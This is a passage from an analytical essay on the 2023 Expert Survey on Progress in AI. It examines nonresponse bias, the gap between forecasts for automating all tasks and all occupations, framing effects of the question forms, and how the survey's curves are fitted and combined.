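A simple calculation can test her claim. Suppose that 10% of the researchers who did not respond in 2023 refused on principle and would all have given less than 5%, and that the other 90% had the same views as the respondents. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 57.8% to about 53%, and the median would not change. If two in twelve refused on principle, as in the poll, the share would be just under 50%. Twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands are too few to show which proportion is closer, but the effect is small only if Grace's guess is about right. If the refusers in the 10% case all believed that HLMI will never come, the 50% date for HLMI would also move later, from 2047 to the year in which the published curve reaches about 55%.

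The fullest argument about the response rate took place in January 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Grace (2024) presented the new results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. A commenter called lilly, who had conducted surveys, replied that a 15% response rate gave little reason to change one's mind about what AI researchers think. Many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, lilly argued, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered it differently. Low response rates are common in surveys of experts, but lilly did not accept this as an excuse, because the survey's loaded subject made bias more likely and it paid far better than most, which should have attracted more people.

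Lilly compared the survey's response rate with the standards of medical journals. JAMA asks for more than 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%, and lilly described a general view that anything below about 70% raises concern. Respondents were also probably younger and worse paid than non-respondents, more often academics, and more familiar with earlier AI Impacts surveys. The preprint did not discuss its response rate until about page 20, whereas lilly was used to seeing it near the start, if not in the abstract. The abstract of the 2025 journal version adds that most groups "responded at similar rates" but still omits the 15% response rate.

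Lilly raised these serious objections despite admitting to being inclined to believe the findings. Lilly belonged to the effective altruism community and had defended an earlier AI Impacts survey to a computer science professor only the week before. Survey research also supports the general mechanism. The National Academies' *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) lists the salience of the topic among the factors that influence whether people take part.

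### The 162 people

Another complaint about missing answers is mistaken. Critics of the 2022 survey claimed that only 162 people, about 4% of those invited, had answered the question about human extinction, which suggests that nearly everyone refused to answer it.

The survey software randomly assigned people to different versions of some questions, so a low number of answers to one version does not mean that everyone else refused to answer it. In 2022, 162 people answered a version about humans failing to control advanced AI, and another 149 answered a version about AI advances causing extinction in general. The separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which also mentions extinction, received 559 answers.

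The 2023 figures can be misread in the same way, because 655 people answered a version about extinction within the next 100 years. Of all respondents, 97% answered the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, and 95% answered one of three versions of the extinction question. AI Impacts calculated how much the missing answers could have biased the medians. If the least concerned 5% of people had dropped out before the end, and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the true medians would lie at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%.

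In the 2022 survey, 179 of the 738 respondents gave no answer on the long-run effects of HLMI. Among the 559 who did, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. If all 179 others would have put it below 10%, the share among all respondents would have been 36%. In 2023, when hardly anyone dropped out, it was 38%. The fall from 48% to 38% therefore doesn't establish that AI researchers became less worried in the year after ChatGPT appeared. In the extreme case, all of it could have come from unconcerned people no longer abandoning the questionnaire halfway.

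### Why the response rate is a poor guide to bias

How much a 15% response rate skews a survey depends on how closely what it measures is related to whether people reply. A survey of AI researchers with that response rate would probably get their average height about right, because height has little to do with answering emails, but it could be badly wrong about how busy they are.

Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva's *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008) pooled 59 studies that had some way of learning about the people who had not answered, such as administrative records or a later follow-up. The response rate was a weak predictor of bias, which varied more between questions within the same survey than between surveys. Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008), in *Issues Facing the Field*, describe nonresponse rates as "poor indicators of nonresponse error". Whether a survey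 meets a journal's 60% threshold therefore does not determine whether its results are sound.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has worked out exactly how the response rate and the bias are related. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity for the difference between the respondents' average and the average for everyone:

error = ρ × √[(1 − *f*)/*f*] × σ

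Here *f* is the fraction of invited people who answered the survey. Across everyone invited, σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how much they disagree, and ρ is the correlation between holding the opinion and answering.

The identity follows from scoring each person 1 for answering and 0 for not answering. The respondents' average opinion differs from the overall average by the covariance between this score and the opinion, divided by *f*, the fraction of people who answered. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the score is √[*f*(1 − *f*)]. Dividing by *f* gives the identity, which is exact and requires no assumption about why people answer.

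If the correlation ρ is zero, the error is zero at any response rate. Otherwise, a lower rate makes the error larger. The middle term is about 2.4 at a response rate of 15% and about 0.8 at 60%, so the same correlation produces roughly three times as much error in the 2023 ESPAI as it would in a survey that just met JAMA's standard. Lilly was right that a low rate is a reason to worry, because it makes a survey more vulnerable to selection, but it doesn't measure how much selection took place.

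### How much selection would change the result

To apply this to the 5% figure, call a researcher "concerned" if he or she gives an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Suppose that a share *p* of everyone invited is concerned, that concerned people answer at the rate *r*₁ and that the others answer at the rate *r*₀. The odds of finding a concerned person among the respondents are then *p r*₁ to (1 − *p*) *r*₀. In other words:

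observed odds = true odds × selection ratio,

where the selection ratio, *r*₁/*r*₀, is how many times likelier concerned people are to answer.

The observed share of 57.8% corresponds to odds of 1.37. If the researchers on the list were evenly split, the true odds would be 1 and the selection ratio would have to be 1.37, with response rates of 17.4% among concerned researchers and 12.7% among the rest. In Meng's terms, a correlation of only 0.07 between opinion and answering would produce that error of 7.8 percentage points at this response rate.

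Correlations of that size arise easily and are hard to detect. Meng estimated a correlation of only about 0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support in a large American survey before the 2016 election. With a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share no better than a random sample of about 400. He calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." By the same formula, if the correlation in the ESPAI were 0.07, its 2,778 responses would measure the share of concerned researchers about as well as a random sample of 40.

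The table shows what other selection ratios would imply. The second column lists response rates for people who gave at least 5% and for people who gave less. The last column applies the same ratio to the 38% of respondents who gave at least 10%.

| Selection ratio | Response rates needed | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 15% and 15% | 58% | 38% |
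| 1.37 | 17% and 13% | 50% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 18% and 12% | 48% | 29% |
| 2 | 21% and 11% | 41% | 23% |
| 3 | 28% and 9% | 31% | 17% |
| 5 | 40% and 8% | 22% | 11% |

So if concerned researchers were even slightly more likely to respond, neither the median nor the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of disaster would hold. The finding that a substantial minority of the field takes the danger seriously is much more robust. Even if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, about three in ten researchers would still give at least a 5% chance, and one in six would give at least 10%.

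Selection could also have worked the other way, with worried researchers less willing to spend 15 minutes on the subject. If people who gave less than 10% were 1.6 times as likely to answer as people who gave 10% or more, the true median would be 10%. One of the extinction questions already has a median of 10%, but only 51.4% of those who answered it gave at least that much. If people who gave 10% or more were 1.06 times as likely to answer it as people who gave less, the true share would be half.

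Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for his work on training models with human feedback, used the same reasoning in his reply to lilly. Roughly 40% of respondents had given at least 10%, and he wrote that if concerned people were three times as likely to answer, the true share would be around 20%. He considered that a serious revision but no worse than the survey's other sources of error. He found a ratio of 3, or even 2, implausibly large for a survey about "progress in AI". The biggest ratios the team had measured between demographic groups were about 1.5, and he expected selection by opinion to be no greater, which would put the true share between 30% and 50%.

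He added that a doubling would imply a serious "piranha problem". In statistics, this is the idea that many large effects cannot all act on the same outcome without interfering with one another, like piranhas in one tank. If opinions about AI risk alone doubled the chance of answering an email about AI progress, dozens of other attitudes should have effects just as large, and there is not enough variation in who answers for all of them. This is a sensible argument against large ratios, but not against 1.37. Christiano's own range of up to 1.5 includes values that would take the median below 5%. His estimate therefore supports the finding that many researchers are worried, but leaves the exact median uncertain.

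He also argued that paying people reduces selection by opinion, because someone can take part for $50 without caring about the subject, although payment may attract more academics and junior researchers. He thought that nonresponse distorts comparisons between questions, or between years, less than it distorts the figures themselves. Comparisons between questions are fairly safe, since random assignment means that the people who answered each question are a fair sample of the same respondents. Comparisons between years depend on selection staying the same between rounds, and the change in completion between 2022 and 2023 is a reason to doubt that it did.

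Grace asked lilly where the impression that many AI researchers are unconcerned came from, and why it should be less biased than the survey. Lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the survey did not match what friends and colleagues thought. A professor's circle of colleagues is also a selected sample, and a far smaller one. Christiano's impression of academic opinion matched the survey.

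Without any assumption about the people who did not answer, the data barely narrow down the share of researchers who would give at least 5%. About 1,560 people did so, which is 8% of everyone with a working address. The true share is 8% if everyone who did not answer would have given less than 5%, and 94% if they would all have given at least 5%. In this sense, lilly was right that one "cannot rule this out". But the same problem affects surveys in medical journals. With a 60% response rate and the same answers, the share could be anywhere from 35% to 75%, so the median would still be uncertain. Any survey with a response rate well below 100% depends on some judgement about the people who did not answer.

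### What is known about the non-respondents

Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using whatever public information they could find on each person's gender, region, citations, place of work and PhD start year. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

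The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues instead describes the first two figures as response rates relative to the average. The difference between the two definitions is slight because so few people responded. A ratio of 0.61 on the journal's definition is about 0.65 on the preprint's. On either definition, the journal abstract's statement that most groups responded at similar rates somewhat overstates the similarity.

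Inverted, these ratios are 1.6 for people outside industry, 1.5 for men and about 1.4 for the less cited. All are at least as large as the 1.37 that would bring the share of concerned researchers down to half. Selection of that size is not unusual, since this survey has it on three characteristics that anyone can look up.

Uneven response rates change the results only if the groups disagree, and answers about risk varied little with seniority or work in industry. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the sample. Even if women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to put the risk at 5% or more, correcting for their underrepresentation would lower the overall share giving that answer by less than one point.

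Correcting for the underrepresentation of people in Asia has the opposite effect, because respondents who had studied there expected HLMI sooner and saw more risk. If people who studied in Asia were as underrepresented as people living there, including them in full would move the HLMI date earlier by less than a year and raise the estimated risk slightly. AI Impacts is right to count this as evidence against the idea that nonresponse inflated the fear of AI.

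Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, wanted the team to go further and reweight the answers so that each group counted in proportion to its size on the original list, as pollsters routinely do. He expected this to make little difference, and the figures above support him. But weighting corrects for non-response only if the women who answered think like the women who did not, and likewise for every other group. If worried engineers at companies were more likely to answer than sceptical ones, giving more weight to engineers at companies would not correct that imbalance and would increase its effect on the overall results.

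### Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject

AI Impacts' best defence is that respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%. These respondents chose "very little" or "a little" when asked how much thought they had given the subject, which meant they had at most talked about it a few times. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to register their alarm, and most of them probably did not know who was running it. AI Impacts concludes in its FAQ that people who are highly concerned about AI are not responsible for the 5%.

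This is a strong reply to the suspicion that AI safety researchers answered the survey in disproportionate numbers, and a cruder calculation supports it. Only 10.3% of respondents said that they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. Even if all of them gave at least 5% and were excluded, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%, so the median would not fall below 5%. A fair correction would exclude only the surplus of safety researchers, not the whole group.

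The reply is weaker against other kinds of selection, because dropping the enthusiasts from the sample does not bring back the people who refused to answer. Dietterich has clearly thought about the question, but neither the full sample nor the group who had thought little about it includes him or anyone who declined for his reasons. Removing the enthusiasts leaves 53%, and assuming that a tenth of non-respondents refused on principle reduces this to 48%. Either correction alone leaves the median at 5%, but both together lower it.

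Selection can also happen among people who have thought little about the long-term effects of AI. They may still have a vague feeling that AI is exciting, unsettling, or overhyped, and that feeling can affect whether they open an email about its future. AI Impacts' test removes people with a strong motive but not this milder kind of selection, which is enough to produce a ratio of 1.37.

Two consecutive tables in the appendix of the 2025 paper appear to contradict each other. In the first, 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a probability of more than 10%. In the second, the median for people who had thought more is 5%, for what appears to be the same question. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, its median must also be more than 10%, so the two figures cannot both be true of the same people.

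The two tables also disagree about extremely good outcomes. In the first, 41% of those who had thought a lot gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance, so their median would be 10% or less, but the second table puts it at 15%. The first table is also hard to reconcile with the overall results. It implies that about 1,000 people who had thought either a lot or a little gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, but only about 1,025 people in the whole survey gave it 10% or more. That would leave about 25 among the roughly 900 who had given the matter "a moderate amount" of thought, which is not believable when the shares in the groups on either side were 34% and 71%.

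Both tables appeared with the same numbers in the January 2024 preprint, so the conflict did not arise in the journal's typesetting. The first table looks like the faulty one, since it disagrees with both the second table and the overall results. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone with a statistics program could check which table is right. Until someone does, it is best not to cite the 71%, including as proof that thinking about AI makes researchers afraid of it. The defence based on people who had thought little uses the separate extinction questions, so it does not depend on either table.

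Christiano concluded from the same group that most machine learning researchers, like most of the public, had not considered the effects of AI very seriously and were reporting an intuitive reaction. He considered this a much larger complication than nonresponse. If he is right, the agreement between the group that had thought little and the full sample is evidence that activists did not produce the 5% figure, but also that little thought went into it.

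### How to find out

If half of the researchers on the list would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, then about 49% of the non-respondents would do so, compared with 58% of the respondents. A follow-up survey would have to detect this fairly small difference.

The 2023 payment pilot was too small to show whether less concerned researchers were less likely to respond. If payment brought in more of them, the paid group's answers should differ from the unpaid group's. But each group had only about 1,000 addresses, which at a 15% response rate would yield about 140 answers. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would then be about 12 points, larger than the difference the pilot would need to detect. The team also offered payment to the unpaid group soon afterwards, so the groups were treated differently only briefly.

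Lilly proposed inviting a smaller random sample, perhaps 4,000 people, and paying each respondent $100. At a 30% response rate, that would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 lilly estimated the team had spent on payments. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant, but the thread contains no answer. The AI Impacts FAQ, written almost two years later, still lists paying some people much more than $50 as a way to measure the bias.

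A better design would concentrate the money on people who had already ignored the survey. The team could pick 650 non-respondents at random, offer them $200 each and follow up by telephone or through colleagues. If 60% of them answered, the team would have 390 responses for $78,000 in payments, with a margin of error of about five points, enough to distinguish 49% from 58%. Müller and Bostrom tried something similar with 28 people and got three replies, so 60% may be optimistic. The survey would also still miss some of the people who matter most. Dietterich, for example, read the questions and declined to answer them for reasons unrelated to the fee.

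## The seventy-year gap between automating all tasks and automating all jobs

In each round of the ESPAI, the survey software randomly gave most respondents a question about machines doing every task and others a question about machines doing every job. In 2023 the first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and the second gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. Nonresponse cannot explain this gap, the oddest result in the ESPAI, because both groups answered.

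The definitions are very similar. HLMI requires machines to beat human workers on both quality and cost at every task. FAOL requires the same for every occupation. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it must be possible to build machines that would "carry out the task better and more cheaply", where "task" refers to an occupation. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

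If every job consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every job. A surgeon examines patients, decides whether to operate, cuts and stitches, and explains the risks to the family, and HLMI would do each of these better and more cheaply. FAOL could come a little before HLMI, because some tasks may belong to no occupation, but it could not come later. So for any year *t*, a consistent forecaster must hold that

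P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*).

The respondents' combined forecasts break this rule in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 round, already called the two questions "logically similar" and reported a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of FAOL within 122.

| Round | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
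|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The 2025 paper by Grace and colleagues has 2136 in its text and 2138 in its appendix for the 2016 date. Counting 122 years from 2016 gives 2138.)

The gap is not a product of the curves that the team fitted to the answers. Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts includes the median answers as people typed them in 2023:

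| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The last row is the most striking, because the FAOL group was asked about a period ten years longer and still gave a fifth of the probability that the other group gave.

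### Whether researchers expect jobs to lag behind tasks

The simplest explanation would be that AI researchers really expect a long delay between machines that can do every task and machines that can do every job. The blogger thezvi finds this absurd, because it would mean that from 2047 machines could do AI research better and more cheaply than people, yet for two generations afterwards there would still be some job they could not do.

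Another answer from the same survey counts against a long lag. The team asked 282 respondents how likely it was, assuming HLMI exists, that machines would then become "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty years. Respondents who thought that jobs would trail tasks by about seventy years would have given a much lower thirty-year figure.

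A third method of estimating the date gives a result close to the HLMI one. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The method is crude, since speech recognition could reach human level decades before robotics does. It also doesn't account for the acceleration that 60% of respondents had noticed during their careers, so its estimates should tend to be too late. The result is therefore some reason to think that the FAOL date of 2116 is less plausible than the HLMI date.

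### The questions that came first

The FAOL group first dated the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and dated that as well. They gave a date for all occupations only after answering these questions.

This sequence could have influenced respondents through anchoring, in which people's estimates move toward a number they have recently seen or given. Someone who has just written "80 years" for the last occupation is likely to write something similar for all occupations. But some of the other answers should have pulled the date for all occupations earlier. In 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks within 10 to 13 years and to do a retail salesperson's job within 10 to 20, depending on where they had studied. If anchoring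 made the date later, the effect must have come from the questions about the AI researcher and the last occupation.

The order of the questions may also have helped people answer well. All occupations are automatable only when the last one is, so dating the last one first is a sensible way to answer. On this view, the FAOL group thought harder than the HLMI group, and its later dates deserve more weight. Between 2022 and 2023, after the team trimmed extreme answers, the average date for the last occupation moved about 32 years earlier and the average date for all occupations about 38 years earlier. Either anchoring or careful reasoning would make the two dates move together.

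However, the conflict with the HLMI forecasts appears before respondents reach the FAOL question. In 2023 these respondents expected machines to be able to do the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher later than the HLMI group expected machines to be able to do every task. The gap was even wider in the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues found that people who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years and the automation of AI research in 124, while people who had studied in Asia expected them in 30 and 109 years. The Asian group also expected all occupations to be automated in 104 years, five years before AI research, even though AI researcher is one of those occupations.

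Whatever causes the gap already affects answers to a question about one job, so naming the last occupation may widen the gap but cannot have created it.

### The instruction that only one group received

The survey told only the HLMI group to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". If researchers expect a war, a pandemic or an economic collapse to interrupt science, those without that instruction should give later dates.

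In the fixed-years form, the average probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, about a third as high. If expected disruption alone explained the difference between the two groups, and a disruption would end progress for good, respondents would have to expect at least a 65% chance of disruption within 20 years. If science would eventually recover, the chance would have to be higher.

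The ten-year figures make this explanation even less plausible. The averages were 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL, again a ratio of about a third, which would require at least a 67% chance of disruption within ten years. The risk of disruption also accumulates, so FAOL should have fallen further behind HLMI at longer horizons. Instead, the ratio was roughly the same at ten and twenty years. It was higher at the longest horizons (24.7% for FAOL to 54.6% for HLMI), although these were 50 years for FAOL and only 40 for HLMI.

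If these respondents had thought that science would probably collapse by 2033, they would hardly have been so optimistic about AI's long-run effects. Many probably took little notice of the sentence. The sentence may account for a few years of the gap but not most of it.

### What people understand by "every task"

thezvi points out that "every task", read literally, is an extremely demanding standard. It covers physical as well as intellectual work, and one exception is enough to fail it. But people asked about "every task" may think of typical tasks, such as translating a document or folding a shirt, and answer for those.

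The 2023 forecasts give some support to this reading, because the one for HLMI was earlier than the one for solving a famous open problem in mathematics without human help. A respondent could defend that order, since few human workers can solve such problems either. But it still suggests that respondents did not look for the hardest task on the list before answering.

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey is a better test. They asked authors from the same two conferences as the early ESPAI rounds about machines that could do "every or almost every task", and got a 50% chance by 2060. With ESPAI's stricter wording, the date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. If respondents had taken "every" seriously, relaxing it should have made the date earlier. The surveys were run in different years and the match could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that "every task" and "nearly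 every task" mean much the same to respondents.

Respondents may also have understood "task" as something narrow and well specified. An occupation includes responsibilities that nobody writes down, such as noticing that a project is going wrong or deciding what to do when two managers want different things. These are literally tasks too, but a machine learning researcher might not count them, because in that field a "task" usually means a benchmark problem with a clear measure of success. The survey's list of 39 tasks uses the word in nearly that sense.

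People may also think of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical, and so expect FAOL to come later, once robots improve. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, the ESPAI team said that testing the questions had suggested this. The team also thought that some people, when asked about occupations, might estimate when machines will be adopted, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. That instruction came with the definition of an automatable occupation, before the questions about particular jobs, and the sentence defining FAOL does not repeat it. Thezvi similarly suggests that respondents might expect society to keep at least one job for humans.

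The jobs that respondents expected to be among the last automated count against both ideas. When Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into standard categories, the largest was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56, management 49, and the arts, media and sport 39. Most respondents seem to have thought of work like their own. If robots' poor dexterity were the main obstacle, plumbers and electricians should have been near the top. If respondents had been thinking of jobs that the public or the law would reserve for people, they should have named more judges and priests.

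The gap may arise partly because people know in detail why their own job is hard, while other people's work tends to look to them like a collection of simple tasks. A question about every task lets AI researchers imagine work from the outside, but a question about their own job does not.

### Naming what might be left over

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, describes how people judge the probability of a category when someone breaks it into parts. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

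P(A, B) = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)],

where *s* is the support. The central claim is that a category usually gets less support as a single phrase than its parts get when somebody lists them. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a random American death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. Listing the parts reminded them of possibilities that they had underweighted.

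For FAOL, the relevant category is failure. Failure by 2050 means that at least one occupation still needs people, which could happen in thousands of ways. Suppose a respondent gives success and failure a support of 1 each, and so puts the chance of success at 50%. The survey then makes her think about surgeons (support 0.5), AI researchers (1) and the job she considers hardest to automate (1.5), and she gives all other jobs together a support of 1. Failure now has a support of 4, so her probability of success drops to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. These weights are invented, but the real curves differ by about that much. The HLMI group reached 50% in 2047, and the FAOL group did not reach 20% until about 2051.

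Support theory therefore correctly predicts the direction of the gap and can account for its size. It also explains why a single sentence about "every task" might make respondents overconfident, since it gives them no reason to list the tasks that machines could fail at.

The theory says that a whole can seem less likely than the sum of its parts, but it does not explain why one part seemed more likely than the whole in the ESPAI. Respondents were surer that machines would still be unable to do an AI researcher's job in 2050 than that they would still be unable to do at least one task. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story to be more likely than a general one that includes it. It would happen if the HLMI group barely thought of AI research when they read "every task".

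The explanations based on typical tasks and on support theory fit together well. People picture ordinary examples when they read "every task", unless they have just considered the hardest jobs, in which case they picture those. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, and the published data are not enough to identify the cause, because the two groups' questions differed in wording, order and instructions.

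### An experiment to separate the explanations

A future survey could vary these differences independently by randomly assigning each respondent a wording (tasks or occupations), a warm-up (estimating dates for the four jobs and the last job first, or going straight to the main question), and an instruction (with or without the sentence about disruption). If as many people answered as in 2023, each of the eight groups would have about 310 people, more than the 202 who answered the FAOL question in the whole 2022 survey.

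The explanations predict different results:

- If the instruction is responsible, the gap will disappear whenever both wordings come with the same instruction.
- If the warm-up is responsible, late dates will follow it even when the main question is about tasks.
- If people understand "task" more narrowly than "occupation", the gap will remain when warm-up and instruction are the same.

Anchoring and support theory both predict that the warm-up affects answers, so distinguishing them would require two more groups of respondents. One group would first name three jobs they expect to be hard to automate, without estimating when that will happen. This would bring obstacles to mind without giving respondents a number to anchor on. The other group would first estimate the date of something remote and irrelevant, such as the first birth on Mars, which would give them a late date without making them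 think of obstacles to automation.

It would also help to ask some people both questions. A respondent who answered 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations could then explain the difference or change one answer. These responses would show how people understood the wording, or which date they abandon when they notice the conflict.

The 2023 data may already allow an easier test. Most of the HLMI group seem to have dated four of the 39 narrow tasks before the main question, and the software picked those four at random. If people who got hard tasks, such as proving publishable theorems, gave later dates for HLMI than people who got easy ones, the examples influenced how they understood "every task". But easy examples cannot be the main cause of the gap, because in 2016 the narrow tasks came after the HLMI question and the gap was still 77 years.

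### Naming the year or naming the probability

The second large framing effect in the ESPAI comes from the question's form. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question in its fixed-probabilities form, naming years, and 837 answered it in its fixed-years form, giving probabilities. The first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34, in 2057. The published date of 2047 lies between them only because the software split respondents about equally between the forms.

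The raw medians differ by the same factor of two. Among people who named years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among people who gave probabilities for dates, the medians were 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years.

The effect also appears in questions about single occupations. In Adamczewski's comparison of the answers about retail salespeople, the median respondent with the fixed-years form gave a 50% chance by 2043. About 85% of those with the fixed-probabilities form thought the chance would reach 50% by then or sooner. In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found differences between the forms on every question about dates, as they had in their pilot studies.

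One plausible reason is that scepticism is easier to express in the fixed-years form, where someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can enter 0% three times. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents name the year in which the chance will reach 90%, which suggests that it eventually will. A doubter can write "never", but has to reject that premise.

Psychologists who study forecasting had found similar differences before 2016, but had not established which form produces more accurate forecasts. The ESPAI team therefore averaged the two. This is reasonable when there is no reason to prefer either form, but nobody knows whether one overestimates and the other underestimates. If one form is accurate and the other is badly wrong, averaging them makes the result less accurate than using the first alone.

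The form of the question also affects comparisons between surveys. Earlier surveys of HLMI dates, including Müller and Bostrom's, used fixed probabilities, which tend to produce early dates. The 2016 ESPAI used both forms. Part of the difference between Müller and Bostrom's 2040–2050 and the first ESPAI's 2061 may therefore come from the question form, in addition to Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition of HLMI.

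The effects of wording and form combine. In 2023, respondents who saw the task wording with fixed probabilities gave an even chance by 2040, while the median respondent who saw the occupation wording with fixed years gave a 10% chance by 2073. Respondents were assigned at random, so these groups differed only by chance. Wording also affects the survey's estimates of extinction risk, although that problem mostly concerns very small probabilities.

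### How the individual answers become one curve

Adamczewski's reanalysis examines how the answers are processed, which involves fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then combining the curves. How the curves are combined matters much more than how they are fitted, as an example with three imaginary respondents shows. A is confident that machines will soon be able to do every job, B is unsure, and C thinks it very unlikely this century.

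| Chance of FAOL by | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Both methods give 2080 as the year with a 50% chance, but most of their other results differ. By 2040 the mean is above 20%, because A pulls it up, while the median does not reach 20% until about 2050. By 2100 the median is 70%, but C pulls the mean down to 58%. For every milestone where he compared the methods, Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it. The median curve is therefore steeper and makes the group look more certain.

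Averaging years instead of probabilities would not work, because the ESPAI team enters a huge number for "never". A few "never" answers are enough to produce the mean in the real data, which is 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL. The median does not have this problem. If A named 2036 for a 50% chance, B named 2080 and C wrote "never", the median year would still be 2080. Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability.

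But the median depends heavily on whoever is in the middle. If B lowered her estimate for 2080 from 50% to 20%, the median would drop by 30 percentage points and the mean by only 10. In the FAOL estimates for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. With few people between the clusters, a small change in who answers could move the median a long way.

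Adamczewski also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities, as some specialists in combining forecasts recommend. The ordinary average hardly distinguishes between an expert who says 1% and one who says 0.1%. If each is paired with a colleague who says 10%, the averages are 5.5% and 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%. He could not use this method here because many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single such value can push the whole result to the extreme. When he capped the extreme values, he found that the published averages roughly match what the method would give if every probability below 10% counted as 10% and every one above 90% counted as 90%. Treating the probabilities this way discards a lot of information, especially since half of the respondents had answered questions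 about precisely the 10% and 90% points.

### Fitting three points with two numbers

The ESPAI team fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. This distribution has two parameters, shape and scale, so it can generally match two points exactly but a third only by chance. Because every respondent gave three points, the fitted curve differs slightly from what many of them said.

The team chose the curve that minimised the squared differences between the fitted and stated probabilities. This treats an error of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, although it changes the odds far more at 99%. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. He judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

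He replaced the gamma distribution with his own proprietary method, which uses flexible curves that match all three points exactly. The individual fits improved, but the combined forecast hardly changed. He says he does not fully understand why the effect was so small, though most of the original fits were acceptable.

More seriously, the FAOL date depends on extrapolation whichever kind of curve is used. The longest horizon in the fixed-years form was 50 years, and the average probability at 50 years was only 24.7%. Half of the respondents therefore gave no information about any year after 2073, and their curves between 2073 and 2116 are extrapolated. Fitting a gamma curve also treats every respondent as believing that FAOL will happen eventually, because the curve must eventually reach 100%. Someone who answers 0%, 2% and 10% may think FAOL will probably never happen, but the fitted curve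 still gives a very late date. When Adamczewski applied the team's method to FAOL, the chance did not reach 80% until 2843.

### One date for both questions

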